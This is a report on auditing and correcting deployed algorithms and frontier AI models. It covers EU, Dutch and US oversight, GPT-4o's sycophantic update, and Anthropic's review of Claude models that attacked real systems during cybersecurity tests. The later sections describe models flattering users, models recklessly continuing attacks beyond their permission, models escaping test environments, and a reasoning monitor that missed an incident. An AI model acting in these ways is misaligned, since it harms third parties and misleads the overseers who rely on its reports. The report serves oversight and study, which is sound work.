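On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users of both services from scam advertisements. It said millions of these ads had been displayed billions of times in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos or images of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment. The Commission also said Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post such ads in bulk.

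The Commission added that the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. The yearly cycle is supposed to prevent this, but Meta identified the risk, reported on it each year and, in the Commission's preliminary view, failed to learn from experience. Meta may still have acted on the risk, because scammers adapt and the problem might have grown without its efforts. Settling that would require knowing how many scam ads Meta blocked and how many it missed. An auditor with inside access could have estimated both from a random sample of ads.

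Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, make it easier to report scam ads in bulk and exchange warnings with banks, among other measures. The Commission's evidence included complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators passed on.

### What outside researchers can see

The DSA lets eligible outside researchers obtain data that is already public on a platform, such as posts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data, but the detailed rules for doing so took effect only on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the first platforms came under the law. KPMG found that platforms had prepared procedures for these requests but had received none in the period covered by the 2025 audits.

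The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access to public data, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. X's terms had prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically, and X has committed in its action plan to changing them.

Outside tests have nevertheless produced evidence missing from the audits. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. Test accounts that had never commented on anything were told "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they were shown. An auditor who checked these explanations against TikTok's documentation could easily miss that they were false.

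Researchers also need the platforms' risk assessments, but the Commission itself refused access to X's, arguing that disclosure could undermine its investigation of X. MLex reports in *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) that the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found in May 2026 that this refusal was maladministration, because the Commission had relied on general grounds without considering whether it could release that particular document.

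## Government rules for algorithms and AI already in use

The Digital Services Act lets platforms choose their own auditors. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, examined nine government algorithms that it had selected itself. The United States ordered its federal agencies to bring their AI up to a minimum standard by April 2026 or stop using it. The EU's AI Act exempts many existing systems as long as their design stays much the same.

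### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) wrote one. This framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, ordinary IT controls such as access and back-ups, and ethics.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) tested nine government algorithms. The auditors looked for algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of careless use, and they wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies. They excluded pilots and algorithms that agencies had already switched off. Because they selected for risk, they warned against drawing conclusions about the whole government.

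An algorithm met the requirements if the organisation had taken measures against every important risk in the framework. One remaining high risk was enough for the algorithm to fail.

| What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to addresses | Met | – |
| Helps judge medical fitness to drive | Met | – |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Met | – |
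| Assesses housing benefit applications | Not met | IT controls |
| Assesses state pension applications | Not met | IT controls |
| Assesses claims for Covid-19 business support | Not met | IT controls |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Not met | Outsourcing, no privacy assessment |
| Searches for earlier registrations of migrants | Not met | Outsourcing, IT controls |
| Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Not met | No bias checks, no privacy assessment |

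The three that passed were all technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed.

Many of the failures had little to do with advanced technology. Six organisations did not know whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to the staff who needed it. An outside supplier developed and maintained the passport photo checker. The contract had no clear terms about the algorithm, so the office using it could not check whether it still worked properly. The office would have struggled to notice if the software had rejected more photos of people with darker skin. Most of the nine organisations did not check for bias and did not routinely have staff who knew how.

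The Court's test measured how well an organisation managed its risks, not how often its algorithm got a case wrong. For example, the agency that paid Covid-19 support had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody knew whether it was refusing the right applications. To find out, the agency would have had to recheck a sample of real decisions, much as Rotterdam did in the blind trial of its welfare model.

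### What followed the Dutch audit

The state secretary for digitalisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it would build a common framework for using algorithms, based partly on the Court's own.

In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the government objected that the Court had marked the police down for lacking a privacy assessment under the GDPR, although a separate law governs police data. That law began to require its own assessment of privacy risks only after the police had started using the crime forecasts, and the police had concluded that their system did not meet the conditions that trigger the requirement.

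A wider review suggested that the nine were not unusual. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and had published only 5% in the national Algorithm Register. The Court found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The government has since told the Dutch House of Representatives that it does not yet want to make registration a legal duty.

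The Court now examines three algorithms a year, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025). At that rate, examining all 433 would take more than 140 years. Other inspectors also examine some algorithms. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

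### Comply or stop: the American rule

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its first memorandum on managing the risks was M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024). A year later, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which Vought, the budget director, presented as a way to remove bureaucratic restrictions.

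M-25-21, issued after the change of government, kept many of the risk management practices in M-24-10. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the new memorandum merges M-24-10's separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety into a single "high-impact" category.

Under the memorandum, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, health, or access to housing or credit. The use is still high-impact if a human reviews the output. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as diagnosing patients and deciding who keeps a benefit, and an agency that disagrees must explain why in writing.

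M-25-21 has no legacy clause. It covers "new and existing AI", and it gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that each high-impact use met the minimum practices. They had to:

- test the system and assess its likely effects
- have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review that assessment
- monitor it for harm
- train its operators and provide suitable human oversight
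- offer people a human review and an appeal where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

An agency that could not do this had to "safely discontinue" the AI function, but its chief AI officer could waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB and renew it every year. Small, temporary pilots were exempt, and the memorandum did not cover national security systems.

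Vought wrote most of these practices with new systems in mind. For instance, he called the testing "pre-deployment", but an agency that had used a tool since 2018 could only test it after deployment. An agency without access to a supplier's model or data could test the tool from outside, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results.

### Counting the government's AI

Agencies must also list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from about 2,133 at 41 agencies in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). Some of this 69% increase comes from more agencies reporting. Agencies labelled 445 of the uses high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026). That is about 12% of the total. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* gives a similar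 share, 13%, for uses that could affect rights or safety under the older definitions.

The inventory leaves out a lot of detail about AI inside ordinary commercial software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) describes listing every such use as impracticable, so agencies report them in consolidated form. This is understandable when an office assistant built on a frontier model may do hundreds of different jobs in one department, but the public may see that an agency has the assistant without learning that caseworkers use it to summarise appeals. Such tools are spreading quickly. At 11 agencies examined in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

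### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the best public account of the April 2026 deadline. The news site contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their updated inventories.

| Agency | High-impact uses after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed uses reported as compliant; 4 retired or returned to development |
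| Labor | 1 reported as compliant |
| NASA | 1 described as having proper guardrails, but with its independent review and monitoring plans unfinished |
| State | 2 with no information about appeals; 1 retired after a pilot |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed use not yet compliant; 1 reclassified |
| Energy | 2 reclassified |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No public update |

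In total, these entries reported 91 uses as compliant, four as incomplete, five as retired or withdrawn, and three as reclassified. Labor and NASA also said they had stopped or removed uses that did not meet the requirements, but gave no numbers. These totals do not give a compliance rate for the 445 high-impact uses, because many of those were not yet in operation and five large departments had posted nothing.

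Agencies made almost no use of waivers. The Department of Energy had one in use, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it did not even class that tool as high-impact. Waivers were rare even for systems that agencies had relied on for years, perhaps because agencies found the practices easy to meet, or easy to record as met. Veterans Affairs filled in nine fields for each of its 90 uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. A completed field means that the department considers the requirement satisfied, but it does not record how often the software misses a tumour.

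Reclassifying a use as not high-impact is the easiest way to comply, because it removes all of the required practices at once. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline and that some removed the high-impact label. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, which are general-purpose AI tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change is defensible, because staff probably use these tools mostly for drafting and searching, and that output is not the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But staff could also use the same tools to rank job applicants. The correct label depends on what staff do with the tool, and the agency may keep no record of that. Dutch organisations had the same incentive to choose a low-risk label, and in both countries the organisation that would have to do the extra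 work makes the first judgement about which label applies.

The Department of Homeland Security's silence is more worrying because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse missing a deadline known long in advance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024, which gave them two years to prepare.

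### The EU's legacy clauses

The EU set later compliance dates for many existing systems and exempted others, then moved some of those dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The table follows the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new versions by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| What was released | Released before | Treatment |
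|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as credit scoring, hiring and welfare | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems linked to regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| Either kind of high-risk system, if intended for public authorities | The dates above | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
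| Components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

The Act's outright bans apply to old and new systems alike.

The original cut-off for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the main duties for credit, hiring and similar systems by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved the legacy clause's cut-off to the new start date. As a result, a hiring model launched in January 2027, which would have had to meet the full requirements under the original law, can now stay exempt indefinitely.

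Suppose two companies separately develop identical loan-scoring models for private banks. The first puts its model on the EU market on 1 December 2027, and the second follows on 3 December. Under the amended AI Act, only the second company has to complete a conformity assessment, manage its model's risks and keep technical documentation. The first company stays exempt even if it sells its model to new banks in 2032, because the exemption depends on when the first copy of a model reached the market. Applicants refused by either model could still use the GDPR to demand an explanation.

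If the first company's customers were welfare offices instead of banks, it would have until August 2030 to comply. A city could therefore use a model like Rotterdam's for more than two years after the rules begin without having to meet them.

### When a change ends the exemption

If a system's design changes significantly after the cut-off, all of the duties for high-risk systems apply to it, including the conformity assessment. The Act does not list which changes are significant. Its closest defined term, "substantial modification", is of limited help because a legacy system has no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with.

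Retraining a credit model on newer data with the same inputs probably doesn't change its design, but adding many new variables, as Upstart planned to do in 2022, probably does. A hiring tool built on a frontier model is harder to classify. If the model's provider replaces it with a new version in 2029, the tool may start to judge applicants quite differently, even though the company that sells the tool has not changed its own code.

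Frontier models themselves come under separate rules for general-purpose models, which give providers of older models extra time to comply but no permanent exemption. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, when the duties began, but had to comply immediately for models released from that date. The 2026 amendments did not change these dates. The delay may matter little for the newest services, since providers replace their models often, but a deployer may still have a 2025 model built into its software.

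### Should older systems be exempt?

The EU defends its approach mainly on grounds of cost and legal certainty. It argues that starting the high-risk duties in August 2026 without the promised standards could have raised companies' costs significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold a product also wants to know it can keep selling it. Complying late can cost more than complying from the start, because missing records are hard to recreate.

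Providers may also respond to a costly new duty by withdrawing the system, which can hurt the people who rely on it. The Dutch auditors initially wanted to examine a risk model that the benefits office had used to choose applications for manual checks, but the office had stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not meet the GDPR's requirements. The auditors noted that the office needed more staff to check applications without the model.

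But the same model also gives a good reason to oppose legacy clauses. The office had used it since April 2013, and the Dutch data protection authority judged its use of nationality discriminatory. An applicant whom it unfairly singled out in 2019, when it was six years old, was harmed as much as if it had been new. Older systems are also more likely to lack test results and records, since their developers had less reason to keep them.

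A legacy clause can also discourage improvements. Suppose a company discovers in 2028 that its exempt hiring model underrates women. If fixing it requires a significant redesign, the company must then meet every other requirement for a high-risk system, so it may prefer a small patch or no change. Competitors with newer products must pay to meet those requirements anyway, which gives the older product a price advantage.

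The 2026 amendments make it easier to look for such problems by letting more providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Read literally, however, the legacy clause places exempt systems outside the entire Act, so their owners may not be able to rely on this permission.

Cost and legal certainty are good reasons to give older systems more time, but they do not justify an exemption with no end date. The EU evidently accepted this for public authorities, which have to comply by August 2030 whether or not they change their systems. It could have set private lenders and employers a similar deadline, with waivers for the few systems that would be dangerous to interrupt. The American experience suggests that someone outside the organisation would also have to check the results, because US agencies could meet their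 deadline by filling in a form or changing a label.

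## Frontier models corrected or reviewed after problems in use and testing

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users complained, and OpenAI restored the previous version within days, without a regulator having to tell it to. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### The update that flattered users

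OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It began rolling out the faulty update on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

The new version was too agreeable. It praised almost any idea, reinforced users' doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users widely shared examples, including some in which the model supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version. The Decoder (2025) reported that this took about 24 hours and that OpenAI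 switched free users back before paying ones.

Facebook took about two years to notice the problem with its emoji weights. GPT-4o's fault became known much faster because a user could see it in a single conversation and post a screenshot. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could undo the update before it knew the cause.

### Why the tests missed it

During training, OpenAI has the model write several answers, scores them with a mix of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

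An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 7 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score the honest answer 3 and the flattering one 6. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 6.2 to 5.2. If its weight falls to 50%, the flattering answer wins by 5.5 to 5.0, even though the individual scores are the same.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release.

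| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it slightly "off" |

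None of the expert testers explicitly reported flattery, though some were concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for flattery, even though its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI therefore lacked figures to check against its standard, whereas Upstart had figures but no standard under which they counted as a problem.

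The user trial was a poor substitute because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the fault. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to do well in a trial that counts them. OpenAI chose to release the update based on those results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then said it would test for flattery before releases and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block one. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, even when the metrics are good, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These announcements would help outside testers, who in Upstart's case could not tell when the model had changed. But OpenAI did not say how strong testers'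 doubts must be to stop a release, and it still makes that decision itself.

### Users who wanted the old version back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their working routines around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

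The final retirement was more gradual. In late January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though in a service of ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI meant 0.1% of all users, the share among those who could choose it was higher. Both times it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept the model available to businesses that had built it into their own software.

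In April, OpenAI withdrew a version that was a few days old, before anyone had time to rely on it. GPT-4o had been in use for 15 months when OpenAI removed it in August. The contrast fits Collingridge's warning about entrenchment.

The protests are good evidence that some people depended on GPT-4o, but weak evidence that the model was good for them. Users' approval had misled OpenAI in April, and people can become attached to a model partly because it agrees with them. A provider that tries to correct such a model may therefore face the most resistance from the users it is trying to protect.

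### Searching old records

Users could see GPT-4o's fault, but Anthropic had to search its own records to discover that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. This apparently prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Nine days after the disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) referred to it, reported three incidents at Anthropic and encouraged other AI companies to conduct similar reviews.

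Anthropic published a fuller account that September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company had first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. Each transcript contains the model's actions, their results and the model's written reasoning. The search mistakenly left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August, while gathering records for METR, the organisation that had studied AI coding tools, and found a fourth incident, from January.

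Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including other tests, training runs and logs from subagents. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show how reliable the search was. A method that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Checking random unflagged transcripts would not help much, because serious incidents are rare. If people read 3,000 and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 470,000 transcripts. Anthropic could learn more by planting invented incidents among the records and counting how many the search catches, much as Guidehouse gave Meta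 invented users and ads.

All four incidents happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions gave the model a fictional target and said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. In the other two incidents, models broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

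### Judging intent

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake. In September it withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. The Ombudsman made a similar error by relying too heavily on officials' descriptions of Robodebt.

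Anthropic used four methods to judge whether a model had really been mistaken:

- reading its reasoning alongside its actions
- stopping the transcript partway through and asking the model questions
- examining its internal activity
- changing the evidence in the transcript and running the model again from that point

The last method resembles Lighthouse's test of Rotterdam's welfare model, and likewise requires access to the model as well as its records.

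Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation, because the copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access.

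A mistaken belief that the systems were not real cannot fully account for the model's behaviour. In reruns, Anthropic added signs that they were real shortly before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, about the same share as without the signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package that way, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of reruns.

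Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the first result may have been luck.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued goals beyond the task. It examined only three of the incidents in depth, because it discovered the fourth much later.

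These judgements are less certain than an error rate. Rewording a question could change a model's answer. For instance, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as private. The tools for reading a model's internal activity can produce false explanations. Anthropic also used language models to classify much of the evidence and could not check every classification by hand.

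As with GPT-4o, the tests before release had not covered the fault, and Anthropic has since added some that do. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models may be safer, but they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

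### Relying on the company's own records

Reviewing past records can uncover harm that nobody has complained about, as long as the records still exist. Anthropic could examine a January test in August because it had kept the transcript. But the company under review decides what to record, how long to keep it and which records to search. The categories Anthropic named do not include customers' conversations, so the review offers little evidence about what Claude has done inside deployers' systems.

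Even complete records can mislead reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads models' reasoning to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the software to treat its actions as harmless. Reviewers should therefore check such reasoning against independent evidence, such as network logs or reports from the organisations affected.

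Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may give it confidential information. The arrangement helped before the investigation started, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing for it. But METR still depends on the records Anthropic kept. The UK's AI Security Institute depended less on Anthropic when it reported a separate incident, because the incident occurred during the institute's own testing of Mythos 5.

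### OpenAI's pauses and its power to halt a job

The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and tightened its security. It also extended automated monitoring to more of its research, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If the software reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

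On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. These times come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the alert fell under the August rule, staff took much longer than the rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

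OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's current controls. One is a central system for stopping research jobs, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the halt system itself fails. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program, because the central system can cut off the model's output to any job.

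The 35 seconds start only after a person or the monitoring software decides to stop the job. It is unclear how much of the delay in September was spent making that decision and how much carrying it out, and a faster switch shortens only the second part. If staff follow it, the rule that they must pause a job when unsure may matter more than the faster switch.

OpenAI also wants a safety case for each major training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September during the pause, defines a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. A safety case requires developers to justify continuing, which reverses the usual presumption in favour of a system already in use. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them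 as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The company also reviews both the model and its safeguards before each wider use. 日本時事新聞 describes three stages.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff doing ordinary work, with access to the internet and company code | Tests of whether it behaves as intended, automated filters, monitoring |
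| Public release | Outside people and organisations | The same tests and filters, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI can find problems during internal use, before customers depend on the model. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI has also started letting outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards on its premises, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Casper and colleagues had recommended this kind of on-site access.

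OpenAI has no fourth review for when a customer puts a released model to a more serious use. A company might use the model to draft letters in March and to screen benefit claims in June. The stakes would be much higher for the people making the claims, but the three reviews would already be over.

### Stopping a model in a customer's operations

The 35-second limit applies to OpenAI's research. Its public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for emergencies and for taking models down, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

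When OpenAI halts its own training job, most of the disruption falls on OpenAI, which said the security work in August had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Stopping a model that other organisations have built into their services disrupts much of their work and affects the people they serve. The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT's users had the previous version to go back to.

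Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to decide which referrals its doctors should read first. The provider discovers a serious fault and can cut off the model within a minute, but it does not know whether the hospital has staff who can sort referrals by hand. Refusing all requests when the control system fails is a sensible rule for a research job, but at the hospital it could mean that a technical failure at the provider delays urgent patients.

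The hospital could prepare by keeping an older model ready and having staff practise working without either model. It would need the same preparation if it decided to remove the model itself, as the US Defense Department decided to do with Claude.

Stopping the model also doesn't correct the referrals it has already put in the wrong order. To find them, the hospital needs a log of which model version handled each referral and what it recommended. The provider may not have those records.

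## Claude in US military systems: removing a model that others depend on

OpenAI decided when to withdraw GPT-4o, but the decision to remove Claude came from a customer, the US Defense Department. In early March 2026 the department ordered its staff to take Anthropic's products off all its systems and networks within 180 days. The order came after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, and was not prompted by a malfunction.

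### How the military came to use Claude

Anthropic brought two lawsuits over the removal. The fullest public account of the background is in a ruling from one of them, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. The department cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

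Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Little is public about what the military did with it. The terms allowed staff to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that connected Claude with the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and said that Anthropic had raised concerns about this with the contractor Palantir.

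The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. It could not see what staff asked Claude Gov to do. The software that monitored requests could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read its results. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to sift through Americans' phone records, the model might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would not have known whether it did.

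### The two restrictions

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

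The department answered that the law and military commanders should set the limits. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said that a supplier that restricts lawful uses is inserting itself "into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time for an exception, which could be unworkable during an operation. Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no say over operational decisions.

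On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation, reportedly the first for an American company.

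### Taking Claude out

The orders applied differently to each group.

| Who | What they had to do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department offices | Remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks | 180 days, until about 1 September |
| Defence contractors | Certify that they did not use Claude in their workflows | Unclear |
| Civilian agencies | Stop using Anthropic's products | None for most |
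| Anthropic | Keep supplying Claude to the department | Up to six months |

A department office could ask for an exemption only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. It also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, according to a memo published by CBS News.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that staff could swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but that retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer. Software built around a model also has to be adapted. Suppose a contractor uses Claude to summarise intelligence reports, and a second program extracts names and dates from the summaries. A new model may arrange the summaries differently or leave out a date, so the contractor has to rewrite the model's instructions and test both programs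 again. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before approving it, and a rival's model would presumably need similar tests.

Contractors also had to work out what counted as using Claude. Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A contractor could quickly remove Claude from its programmers' tools, but any code they had written with it in 2025 would still be in its product. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a compliance crisis and had no clear guidance on such products.

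The Justice Department later described a much narrower ban. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. Contractors could also use it, under a general licence, to write software for the department's national security systems, unless the department separately told them not to. Those assurances covered only one of the two laws that Hegseth had used.

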